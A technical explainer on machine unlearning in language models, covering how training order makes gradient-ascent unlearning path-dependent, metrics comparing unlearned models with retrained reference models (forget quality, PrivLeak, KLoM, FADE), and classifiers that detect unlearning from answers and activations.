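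When a model is trained in stages, its final weights can depend on the order of the stages. Take a model with a single weight that starts at 0. Stage A has a target of 1, and stage B has a target of 0. Each stage minimises the squared distance to its target plus the squared distance to wherever the weight was when the stage began. If A comes first, the weight moves to ½ and then to ¼, but if B comes first, it stays at 0 and then moves to ½.

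Suppose the developer has to remove the data from stage B. The reference model has only been through stage A, so its weight is ½ in both cases. The model that trained on B first already has this weight, while the one that trained on B last has to rise from ¼ to ½. Gradient ascent on B's data with step size ½ does this exactly, because the gradient at ¼ is ½. But the same step takes the other model from ½ to 1. No single step size is right for both, so someone who doesn't know the order can't tell which one to use.

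### How the gap grows

Yu and colleagues prove a more general version for linear regression with more weights than examples. Each stage fits a dataset with inputs $X$ and answers $y$ by minimising

$$\lVert X\theta-y\rVert_2^2+\mu\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ is the result of the stage before. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and the other on B and then on A. Both then go through the same gradient ascent on a forget set of $k$ examples with inputs $X_U$ and answers $y_U$. The theorem states that, after enough steps $t$,

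$$d\big(\theta_{AB}^{(t)},\theta_{BA}^{(t)}\big)\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_U^2\,\lVert P_U\Delta\theta_0\rVert_2^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho_\star)^{2t}.$$

The distance between the two models' predictions grows exponentially. The other symbols come from the steps of the proof.

The proof first shows that the models differ before unlearning starts. Their initial gap, $\Delta\theta_0=\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}$, is a linear function of the answers in the two datasets. This function is zero for all possible answers only if every input in A is at right angles to every input in B, which has probability zero when the inputs come from continuous distributions. If the inputs don't meet this condition, the gap is zero only if the answers satisfy an exact equation, which also has probability zero.

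The next step follows the gap through gradient ascent. With step size $\eta$, one update is

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top(X_U\theta_{t-1}-y_U).$$

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels $y_U$ and leaves $\Delta\theta_t=(I+M_U)\,\Delta\theta_{t-1}$, where $M_U=\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U$. Each step multiplies the gap between the models by the same matrix, $I+M_U$. With one weight, one forget example whose input is 1, and $\eta=0.05$, the multiplier is 1.1. Two models that start 0.01 apart are $0.01\times1.1^{50}\approx1.17$ apart after 50 steps.

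With many weights, only part of the gap grows. Gradient ascent moves the weights only along directions spanned by the forget-set inputs. For example, if every forget example has a zero in position 7, weight 7 never moves. The matrix $P_U$ projects the gap onto those directions, and the rest of the gap stays constant. By a lemma, $P_U\Delta\theta_0$ is nonzero with probability one, so some part of the gap grows.

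The gap grows at different speeds in different directions, multiplying by $1+\lambda_j$ at each step along an eigenvector of $M_U$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. The average of the $\lambda_j$, weighted by the share of the squared gap in each direction, is $\rho_\star$. Because $(1+\lambda)^{2t}$ curves upwards, the gap grows by a factor of at least $(1+\rho_\star)^t$ over $t$ steps. For example, if the squared gap is split equally between directions with rates of 0.05 and 0.15, then after 50 steps the gap is about 766 times its original size, well above the lower bound of $1.1^{50}\approx117$.

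We still need to show that the gap in the weights affects predictions. If there are at least as many random test inputs as forget examples, then with probability one the predictions on those inputs are sensitive to weight changes in every direction the forget set spans. The smallest such sensitivity is $\sigma_U>0$. The constant part of the gap can partly cancel the growing part at first, so the theorem applies only once the growing part is at least twice as large as the constant part. Allowing for this cancellation halves the bound, and squaring the half gives the 4 in the denominator.

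If both models were within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, the distance between them could be at most $4\varepsilon$. A distance that grows exponentially eventually exceeds this bound, and then at least one model violates retrain equivalence. In the one-weight example, two predictions that are 1.17 apart can't both be within 0.58 of the right prediction.

### How much the theorem proves

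The long run is not very informative by itself, because gradient ascent ruins both models regardless of the gap between them. Suppose the forget example's answer is 1 and the two weights start at 0.90 and 0.91. After 50 steps they are at about −10.7 and −9.6, both absurd. In practice developers stop much earlier, so the relevant part of the proof is that gradient ascent never shrinks the gap between the weights. A difference caused by the order of training is therefore still there when unlearning ends. If that difference was small to begin with, both models could still be within tolerance.

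The argument also compares both models with one shared reference model. This is right when the forget set is a whole stage, as in the example with stages A and B. If the forget data is spread over several stages, retraining with the stages in each order gives two different reference models, so some of the gap between the unlearned models is correct. Gradient ascent still fails in the long run, because the gap between the reference models is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. But after short runs, a difference between two unlearned models doesn't prove that either is wrong.

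Yu and colleagues describe an "impossibility triangle" in which an unlearning algorithm can have at most two of three properties: path-independence (it works without knowing the training history), retrain equivalence and locality. They prove this for one local method, gradient ascent, on linear models. They conjecture that it also holds for every local method and for language models, and their experiments support the conjecture.

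### Four orderings of the same training

The experiments used pretrained Llama models with about 1, 8 and 13 billion parameters and pretrained Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion. Each model went through four stages of fine-tuning: general instructions, the TOFU authors, grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and refusals that begin "Sorry, I can not assist you" in response to unsafe requests. The refusals were the data to unlearn. Yu and colleagues chose them as a realistic training stage, though removing them makes the model less safe. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and the other three stages always came in the same order.

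Under this design, the four versions can share one reference model, because leaving out the refusals gives the same three-stage sequence every time. Yu and colleagues didn't train that model, so the results show how far the four versions diverge but not which is closest to it.

They then applied one epoch of gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model. The table shows their forget score under gradient ascent, which is how much the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rephrasings of it fell. They used a smaller learning rate when unlearning on the two largest models, so the scores are mainly comparable within a column.

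| Position of the refusal stage | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Forgetting was slowest when unlearning came straight after the model had learned the refusals, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. For Qwen2.5-14B the score is negative, so refusals became more likely on average. Over all three methods, refusals learned last had the lowest score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and method. Yu and colleagues mention one exception, Qwen2.5-1.5B with SimNPO, but their results contain another, Qwen2.5-14B with SimNPO. They don't know what causes the effect.

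The damage unlearning did to other abilities also depended on the order of the data. The change in GSM8K accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points between orderings, and by 28 points for Qwen2.5-14B under gradient ascent. For Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, some pairs of models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged within a few steps, so a model's answers beforehand don't predict how it will respond to unlearning.

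In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a refusal and two differently worded harmful replies to each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent on one of the harmful wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, both harmful wordings became unlikely. In the other four, only the targeted wording did.

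The cost of training limited how often Yu and colleagues could repeat these runs. They report four random seeds for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the results for each ordering varied little across seeds in the first steps and more later. Path dependence also persisted in that model when they changed the learning rate. The experiments covered only short fine-tuning stages and didn't test content that a model learned in the middle of pretraining.

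### Ways around the theorem, and later work

Yu and colleagues exclude three kinds of method from their claim: methods that use retain data, methods that change the original training to make later deletion easier, and certified methods, which rely on stronger access or assumptions. The first group includes most methods used in practice, because developers usually add a retain loss. Yu and colleagues expect that, for demanding tasks, these methods will need amounts of retain data that grow with the full retain set, which would bring back the computation that local methods avoid. On their project page they add that path dependence persists with "reference-based regularization", but this term refers to NPO's comparison with the original model, not to retain data.

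A developer can also give up path-independence and use a method that depends on the training order. A company that trained its own model knows that order, so the restriction mostly affects people who unlearn on someone else's model. Even without records, they may be able to recover some of the history. According to *Fresh in memory* (2025), a single direction in a model's activations separates data it has never seen, data it saw long ago and data it saw recently, and this separation remained after 30 more epochs of training on all the data mixed together. An unlearning method might use that signal to adjust to the training order, though a developer who knows the order still may not know what the reference model would predict.

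Later work has not settled the problem. In *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from one fixed model and vary the order of the deletion requests. They point out that Yu and colleagues' setting differs both in the history that varies and in the information the method can use. Their analysis helps explain why gradient ascent behaves so badly. When each update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two models closer together, the effect of earlier history fades. A multiplier of 0.9 instead of 1.1 would shrink the gap of 0.01 to about 0.00005 in 50 steps. But shrinking the gap helps only if the updates move both models towards the right place, which usually requires training on retained data, and Yu and colleagues exclude that. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), on repeated edits that remove concepts from a model, also reports that the result depends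 on the order of the edits, especially when the concepts overlap more.

Certified methods face a related difficulty if they ignore how the model was trained. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) considers, as a thought experiment, a procedure with a fixed number of steps whose guarantee holds for any starting weights. Roughly, such a procedure would also have to work on an untrained model, where it would amount to training from scratch, so it can't take much less compute than retraining. The argument assumes that training to a slightly lower standard takes about as long as training to the full one. This need not always be true, so the paper presents the problem as a tension rather than a strict impossibility.

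## Measuring closeness to the reference model

Training a reference model on TOFU and MUSE takes little compute, so researchers can train one alongside an unlearned model and compare the two directly. They have to choose which outputs to compare and how to turn the differences into a number.

### Forget quality

TOFU's measure starts from the *truth ratio*, which compares how likely a model considers wrong answers with how likely it considers the right one. For a question $q$, Maini and colleagues define it as

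$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer and $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of five false versions of it. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so long answers don't lose out. They use a paraphrase because fine-tuning may inflate the probability of the exact wording in the dataset.

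Suppose the original model gives the right genre for Montenegro an average probability of 0.90 per token and the false genres 0.36. Its truth ratio is 0.36/0.90 = 0.4. A reference model might give them 0.60 and 0.54, for a ratio of 0.9. If unlearning lowered the right answer to 0.20 and left the false ones at 0.50, the ratio would be 2.5, which is further from the reference model's 0.9 than the original model's 0.4 is.

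Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model. They compare the two lists with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the reference model. The test finds the widest gap between them,

$$D=\sup_x|F_U(x)-F_R(x)|,$$

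and converts it into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least this wide if both lists came from the same distribution. With $n$ and $m$ ratios in the lists, their formula works out to

$$p = 2\exp\left(-2D^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\right),$$

capped at 1. This p-value is the *forget quality*. A value near 1 means that the test can't separate the models.

For example, with a forget set of five questions, the reference model's ratios might be 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and the unlearned model's 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.85 and 1.1. Three of the unlearned model's ratios are at most 0.6 and none of the reference model's are, so $D=0.6$. The formula gives $p\approx0.33$, which is no evidence of a difference. With 40 questions and the same $D$, $p$ would be about one in a million.

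Forget quality depends on the size of the forget set as well as on how close the models are. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions and its largest has 400. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of 0.40 on the smallest and about $2\times10^{-7}$ on the largest, so scores on the two sets are hard to compare.

Maini and colleagues checked the test on models whose training history they knew. Reference models trained on different shares of the data were indistinguishable on the forget questions, with p-values from 0.77 to 0.99. Comparing the original model with the reference model for the largest forget set gave a p-value of about $10^{-19}$. None of their four baseline unlearning methods raised the p-value to the usual threshold of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. Some did on larger sets, but only after the models had become unusable.

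TOFU also measures how well the model still works, because a model that writes gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities and pass the test for that reason. The test also pools all the questions, so it can miss differences on individual questions. If the unlearned model had a ratio of 0.7 on one question and 1.2 on another, and the reference model had the reverse, the two lists of ratios would be the same.

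### PrivLeak

MUSE tests whether someone could tell that the forget set was ever in the training data. Lee and colleagues use a membership test called Min-K% Prob, which scores a passage by its least expected tokens. Text that a model has trained on usually contains fewer surprises. They score passages from the forget set and from held-out articles that none of the models trained on, and summarise the comparison as an AUC. In their results, this is in effect the chance that a forget passage looks *less* familiar to the model than a held-out one. It was about 0 for the original model on news articles and 0.47 for the reference model. PrivLeak is the relative difference from the reference model, which they report as a percentage:

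$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearn}})-\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}.$$

Dividing by the reference model's AUC accounts for differences between the forget and held-out passages that are unrelated to training. A large negative value means under-unlearning, where the forget passages still look familiar to the model, and a large positive value means over-unlearning, where they look less familiar than text the model never saw. Values from −5 to 5 pass the benchmark.

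These are some of the results on news. The last two columns give word overlap with the right answers to questions about the forget set and the retain set.

| Model | PrivLeak | Forget-set questions | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Original | −99.8 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training loss on retain set | 108.1 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
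| Gradient ascent, KL divergence on retain set | −96.1 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO, training loss on retain set | 105.8 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO, KL divergence on retain set | −95.8 | 49.0 | 45.4 |

Plain gradient ascent almost passes the PrivLeak test because it damages the model so badly that every passage becomes about equally improbable. NPO with a training loss on the retain set makes forget passages far less probable than they should be, yet the model still answers questions about them much better than the reference model does. PrivLeak detects that this model has lost too much of the wording, but not that it has kept too much of the content. The benchmark's other forget-set scores treat lower as better instead of measuring closeness to the reference model, so a model that scores 0 on forget-set questions does best, even though the reference model scores 33.1.

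Researchers still use PrivLeak. *GROM* (2026), which edits a few layers to suppress chosen tokens without further training, reports a PrivLeak of −0.22 on one of MUSE's two datasets, very close to the reference model's 0. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that Min-K% Prob can vary a lot with the random sample of passages, so small differences in PrivLeak may mean little.

### Forgetting too much

The idea that excessive forgetting reveals unlearning predates language-model unlearning. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) worked with image classifiers in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* and called it the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

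In one experiment, the forget set was 100 images. The original classifier got none of them wrong. A classifier retrained without them got 29% wrong, presumably because it could still recognise most of them from similar images. A baseline called hiding got all of them wrong, which no ordinary classifier would do. When the forget set was a whole class of images, the retrained classifier also got every one wrong, so hiding matched it. The right amount of forgetting therefore depends on what a model can learn from the remaining data, and the highest possible error can reveal that a model has been altered unless the retrained model has the same error.

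Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, built a correction into their method. SCRUB trains a classifier to disagree with the original model on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere, which drives the error on the forget set very high. They note that an unusually high error makes the deleted examples identifiable, so they added a step called rewinding:

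1. They run SCRUB as usual and save a copy of the model after every epoch.
2. They collect held-out examples of the same kinds as the forget set and measure the final model's error on them. This estimates how often a model errs on such examples without having trained on them.
3. They return to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that estimate.

The held-out examples replace the retrained model, because retraining would defeat the purpose of unlearning. Kurmanji and colleagues report that rewinding made membership inference much harder.

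Rewinding corrects only the average error. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) followed individual images while SCRUB ran and compared the outputs with those of retrained models. Different images came close to the retrained models' outputs at different times, and many then overshot, so no single stopping point suits them all. They call this the missing targets problem. A method that raises the loss needs to know how far to raise it for each example, and that can be learned only from a reference model.

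### KL divergence of margins

If each example has its own target, a measure should compare the models one example at a time. Georgiev and colleagues propose the KL divergence of margins (KLoM), which they used to judge a method that trains towards an estimate of the reference model's outputs. The margin is how far a classifier's score for the right class is ahead of its scores for the others. For an example $x$,

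$$\text{KLoM}(x)=D_{\text{KL}}\Big(f_x\big(A(D_r)\big)\,\Big\|\,f_x\big(U(A(D),D_f)\big)\Big),$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $U$ the unlearning method and $f_x$ the margin on $x$. Both arguments are distributions over many models.

To estimate closeness to the reference model, Georgiev and colleagues train 100 models without the forget set, train another 100 on everything, and unlearn the forget set from each of the second group. For each example, they sort the models' margins into 20 bins, giving one histogram per group, and compute the KL divergence between the two histograms. They assign empty bins a probability of $10^{-5}$, which caps the divergence at about 12. A divergence of zero means the histograms are the same. They repeat this for examples from the forget set, the retain set and a validation set, and report the 95th percentile as well as the average, because a few badly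 handled examples may barely change the average.

In an older test, U-LiRA, an observer guesses whether a model unlearned an example or never saw it. A classifier that always returns the same output gets a perfect score, because the observer can only guess at random and is right half the time. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradient ascent could get a nearly perfect U-LiRA score if they raised the learning rate until accuracy on new images had dropped by 20%. This doesn't produce a good KLoM score, because the damaged classifier's margins are very different from a retrained one's.

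Earlier methods often had worse overall KLoM scores than the original model with no unlearning applied. This comparison puts them at a disadvantage because the CIFAR-10 forget sets contained at most 500 of the 50,000 training images. The original model is already close to the reference model on almost all other images, while a method that disturbs the whole model is penalized on all of them.

They also point out that retraining on the retain set is only one possible reference. Any useful distribution of models that doesn't depend on the forget set would work, such as models from a different training procedure.

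### FADE

For a language model, the output is a piece of text and there is no single margin. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, propose Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), which lets the models supply the answers to compare. For a question $c$,

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{unl}}(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{unl}}(\cdot\mid c)}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{unl}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right],$$

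where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{unl}}$ are the probabilities that the reference and unlearned models give to an answer $x$. This is the KL divergence in one direction plus the KL divergence in the other. The first term is large if the unlearned model considers the reference model's answers unlikely, and the second is large in the reverse case. Real models have far too many possible answers to sum over, so Cho and colleagues sample 100 answers per question from each model and average the log ratios.

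Suppose that the Montenegro question has only three possible answers, each a single token, and that the truth ratio uses one false answer. The unlearned model has learned to refuse nine times out of ten.

| Model | Romance | Historical fiction | "I do not know" | Truth ratio | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 6.07 | 0 |
| Another reference | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 4.44 | 0.02 |
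| Original | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.4 |
| Unlearned | 0.085 | 0.014 | 0.901 | 6.07 | 6.1 |

For the unlearned model, the first term is $0.85\ln10+0.14\ln10+0.01\ln(0.01/0.901)\approx2.23$ and the second is $-0.085\ln10-0.014\ln10+0.901\ln90.1\approx3.83$. The truth ratio does not count refusals, so it equals the reference model's, and forget quality would be perfect if every question gave this result. By FADE, however, the unlearned model is slightly further from the reference than the original model was.

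The row for another reference model gives the noise floor. Cho and colleagues estimate theirs by computing FADE between reference models trained with three random seeds.

### Rescoring methods that did well

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU and applied five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and a version of direct preference optimization (DPO). None of them brought FADE close to the noise floor. Under DPO and NPO, FADE often levelled off far above the floor. Under gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss, it rose as unlearning went on. Inverted hinge loss came close to the best possible forget quality on the largest forget set and kept the model's general usefulness. But for at least one forget-set question, about the profession of an invented author's father, the resulting model's most likely output was the word "the" repeated over and over.

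For the same question, one reference model's most likely answer was that he is a professional videographer, with a probability of about 30%. Two other reference models gave that answer about 6% and 0.2%, so the probability of a single answer can vary widely between reference models. DPO gave it less than one in a million, far below that range, and its most likely reply was a refusal.

They also show how much forget quality depends on the wording of the answers. They report it as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is best. On the smallest forget set, gradient ascent improved forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still reproduced some of the forget-set answers word for word. When they computed the truth ratio with the original answers instead of the paraphrases, the score fell to −31.05. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the stated method, since even two lists of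 40 ratios that don't overlap at all can't give a p-value much below $10^{-23}$. The −5.03 is also still a clear failure by the usual threshold. But the reproduced answers show that a large improvement in forget quality can be misleading, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Image generators gave a similar result. Cho and colleagues tested four methods for making a model lose an artist's style, using an approximation of FADE because exact probabilities take too much computation for these models. For Monet, the original model's FADE was 84.4, and two reference models were 0.27 apart. The four methods raised FADE to between 171.6 and 334.7. The worst, EDiff, had a 99% success rate by the usual measure, which is whether a classifier still recognises the style. When asked for a style they had never seen, the reference models consistently produced images in another recognisable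 style, whereas EDiff produced images with hardly any style, which Cho and colleagues describe as a Streisand effect.

A model's FADE can rise even as the forbidden knowledge becomes harder to get at, because the model now writes things a reference model never would. Log ratios add up over the tokens of an answer, so long gibberish counts heavily. One such answer from the NPO model contributes 188 to the average, against 62 for DPO's short refusal. Cho and colleagues ran all the language methods with the same learning rate and number of epochs, and gentler settings might have left some of them closer to the reference.

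### When there is no reference model

Forget quality and PrivLeak need one reference model, FADE needs a few to find its noise floor, and KLoM needs about 100. All four therefore work only for content that developers can leave out of a cheap training run. For knowledge from pretraining, researchers use substitutes for the reference model.

On WMDP, chance accuracy stands in for the reference model's score. *TULIP* (2026) follows the usual practice of aiming for 25% accuracy on the four-choice questions while preserving accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. On the 1,273 biology questions, random guessing scores between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of cases. A score of 15% would therefore be evidence that the model still has the knowledge and steers away from the right answers. A score of 25% is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a model that always picks the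 same letter also scores about 25%. Chance may also be the wrong target, since a model trained without any texts on dangerous viruses could probably still rule out some options from general biology.

*KUDA* (2026) similarly counts unlearning on TOFU as successful when the truth ratio is about 1, meaning the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But even a reference model favors some answers over others. In the example above, its ratio was about 6 because it gave romance a higher probability than historical fiction, so a ratio of 1 would have been too low.

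Held-out data can supply the target, as in SCRUB's rewinding, so a developer doesn't have to guess it. For PrivLeak, a developer without a reference model could assume an AUC of 0.5, which Lee and colleagues say is usually about right. This works only if the held-out passages resemble the forget set, and for a whole field such as virology there may be no similar text that the model hasn't seen.

An older model from before the content existed is another candidate, but it also lacks other things the reference model learned. Maini and colleagues compared the plain Llama-2-7B, which had never seen any of the invented authors, with the reference model for each forget set. Forget quality was 0.17 on the smallest set, 0.03 on the middle one and 0.003 on the largest. By the usual threshold, a model that never learned the content failed two of the three tests, probably because it hadn't learned from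 the other authors what an answer about an author looks like.

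## Detectability as a test of unlearning

A developer who can't train a reference model can still test whether a model's unlearning is detectable. Chen and colleagues did this with WMDP, whose hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining. They trained a classifier to predict from a single answer whether the original or the unlearned model wrote it.

### Telling the models apart by their answers

They started from four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and made two unlearned versions of each, one with RMU and one with NPO. All the models answered questions from WMDP, MMLU and UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat prompts. The classifier was a small language model that converts text into a list of numbers, with two extra layers that classify the text from those numbers. It was trained on answers to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions. The table gives its accuracy, in percent,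 on answers to 355 new questions from each collection.

| Model | RMU, WMDP | RMU, MMLU | RMU, UltraChat | NPO, WMDP | NPO, MMLU | NPO, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |

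Both models answered every test question, so each figure is based on about 710 answers. Random guessing would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of cases, and the classifier did no better than that on MMLU and UltraChat answers from Zephyr unlearned with RMU.

RMU is easy to detect on WMDP questions because the answers are garbled. On unrelated questions, how easy it is to detect depends on the model, and Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models show stronger traces. That conclusion is based on only four models, and the RMU settings differed between them (the size $c$ of the random target ranged from 6.5 to 460). Unlearning was also slightly harder to detect in the 14-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion one. Size may well matter, but the settings could also explain the pattern.

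The classifier detects NPO almost perfectly largely because NPO damages the model. Yi's accuracy on MMLU fell from 72% to 42% under NPO, but only to 71% under RMU. Asked an MMLU question about public health, the NPO version of Yi returned a string of placeholder tokens that never occur in normal text. This damage is obvious without a classifier, and no developer would release the model. Qwen lost only about five points on MMLU under NPO, yet the classifier still recognised 99.7% of its answers. Multiple-choice accuracy can miss a good deal of damage, because it depends only on which option the model prefers and not on whether it can write a coherent sentence.

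High accuracy proves that the answers differ, but low accuracy proves much less because a better classifier might have succeeded. For Yi under RMU, Chen and colleagues tried four encoders as the base of the classifier, and accuracy on UltraChat ranged from 60% to 87%. Accuracy also depended on the training data. A classifier trained only on WMDP answers got 61% on Yi's MMLU answers, compared with 96% for one trained on the mixed data.

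An observer could also do better than these figures suggest by asking many questions, because the classifier judges one answer at a time. Suppose it is right about 67.6% of the time, as for Llama on UltraChat, and is equally likely to err in either direction. A majority vote over the answers to 51 unrelated questions would then be right about 99.6% of the time about whether the model had been unlearned. Chen and colleagues also tested repeated samples, but they counted a prediction as correct if the classifier got any one of five samples right. Accuracy on UltraChat rose to 74.6%, but this isn't evidence of better detection, since guessing at random on five independent samples would score 97% by the same rule. In their more informative paraphrasing test, another model reworded Llama's answers and accuracy under RMU dropped by less than one percentage point, so the classifier doesn't depend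 on exact wording.

### Activations and next-token probabilities

Unlearning is much easier to detect from a model's activations than from its text. Chen and colleagues recorded the final layer's activations while each model answered questions, and trained a small neural network on them. The network was at least 98% accurate for every model, with both unlearning methods and on all three question sets. For Zephyr under RMU on MMLU, where the two models' answers look alike, its accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 53.7% from text.

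To locate the difference, Chen and colleagues took the activations from answers to 3,000 MMLU questions and found the direction along which they vary most. NPO clearly shifted the final-layer activations along this direction. RMU caused no clear shift there, but it did shift activations in the middle layers it had changed. The shift was slight in Zephyr's seventh layer and much clearer in layers 13 to 15 of Yi, which fits with how easy Yi was to detect from text. RMU's trace also reaches the final layer, but only a nonlinear method could detect it there.

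The next-token probabilities change too. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero if the model is certain. On WMDP prompts, Zephyr's average entropy was 1.96 before unlearning, 3.88 after RMU and 0.001 after NPO. If the logarithm is natural, these correspond to a choice between about 7 equally likely tokens, about 48, and just one. On MMLU prompts, RMU barely changed the entropy (from 3.37 to 3.48), but NPO lowered it to 0.46.

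A model that had never read about plague would probably be less sure of its answers than the original, so unlearning should produce some increase. Without a reference model, we can't say whether 3.88 is too high. The value after NPO is much easier to judge, since not knowing about plague shouldn't make a model almost completely certain of what to write next.

Chen and colleagues also used these probability statistics to guess whether a prompt belonged to the forget set, and were right more than 70% of the time. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* uses a stricter version of the U-LiRA test and reports that it can detect unlearned texts with very high confidence. Finding which texts a model has unlearned is a different task from detecting whether it has unlearned anything, and a model could pass one test and fail the other.

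### The missing control

Chen and colleagues applied their classifiers only to unlearned models and their originals. Nobody has a reference model for WMDP, but they also left out models that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning. Even the largest test, in which a classifier picked the source of an answer from eight candidates, used only the four originals and their unlearned versions.

The classifier has learned to separate the original model's informed answers from garbled ones. A reference model's answers to WMDP questions would presumably be fluent but often wrong, unlike either group, so we don't know how the classifier would label them. It might flag them as unlearned because the original wouldn't have written them, or attribute them to the original because they read normally.

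The lack of a control matters less for the garbled answers, which ordinary training rarely produces, but it matters a lot for the classifier's 96% score on Yi's answers to MMLU questions. RMU retrained three of Yi's layers, and any further training of those layers might have changed the model's style enough for a classifier to detect. Fine-tuning the same layers on harmless text for the same number of steps would have provided a control and taken about as much compute as the RMU run. If the classifier had also flagged that model as unlearned, it would have been detecting further training, not unlearning.

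One result suggests that the activation classifiers respond to something specific to RMU. Chen and colleagues tested classifiers trained on one model on the others. The one trained on Zephyr was 99% accurate on Qwen and Yi, and 75% accurate on Llama. It can't simply have been flagging everything that differed from the original Zephyr, because then it would have misclassified the original Qwen and Yi, which are very different from Zephyr. But the classifier trained on Llama scored between 49% and 58% on the other three, which is close to guessing. It is also puzzling that the transfer works at all, because the individual activations of separately trained models don't correspond to one another. The classifier may have picked up something coarse, such as how spread out the activation values are.

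### A fair test

Yoon and colleagues concede that nobody can check indistinguishability directly, and ask researchers to compare with a retrained model or, failing that, a clearly stated proxy. On a benchmark like TOFU, where training is cheap, a fair test could go as follows:

1. State what the observer can see, how many questions it may ask, and whether it knows the topic that may be missing. For Zephyr under RMU, the answer depends entirely on these choices.
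2. Train 39 reference models with different random seeds. Train 40 original models with other seeds and make each of them unlearn the forget set.
3. Train the detector on 20 reference models and 20 unlearned ones.
4. Run the detector on the other 19 reference models and set the threshold at the highest score that any of them gets. With 19 models, this gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on average.
5. Run the detector on the 20 unlearned models it hasn't seen, and count how many it flags.

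This test is fair mostly because it treats a whole model as one data point. In the WMDP experiments, however, the training and test answers for each comparison came from the same two models, so the classifier showed only that those two models differ. Two reference models trained with different seeds also differ, and a classifier with access to activations might separate them just as well. Its accuracy on such a pair is the noise floor for this test, and only accuracy above that floor is evidence of unlearning.

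Fixing the error rate in advance also keeps evaluators from trying detectors and thresholds until some combination happens to separate the models in the test set. If they set the threshold using only the reference models and choose the detector using only the training models, the final 20 models can't influence either choice.

Testing 20 models can be enough to show that unlearning is detectable, but not that it is undetectable. If the detector flags all 20, its true hit rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. If it flags only one, the number expected from blind guessing, its true hit rate could be as high as about 22%. A developer who wants to claim indistinguishability has to test more models and try several kinds of detector, because one detector's failure doesn't show that others would fail.

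The test should also include reference models that have had some harmless fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune released models, and a detector that flags every fine-tuned model would have little use outside the experiment. For knowledge from pretraining, where step 2 is impractical, a copy of the original model with harmless fine-tuning is the easiest control to make. Comparing against it can show how much of the signal comes from further training, but not how a model that never learned the material would behave.

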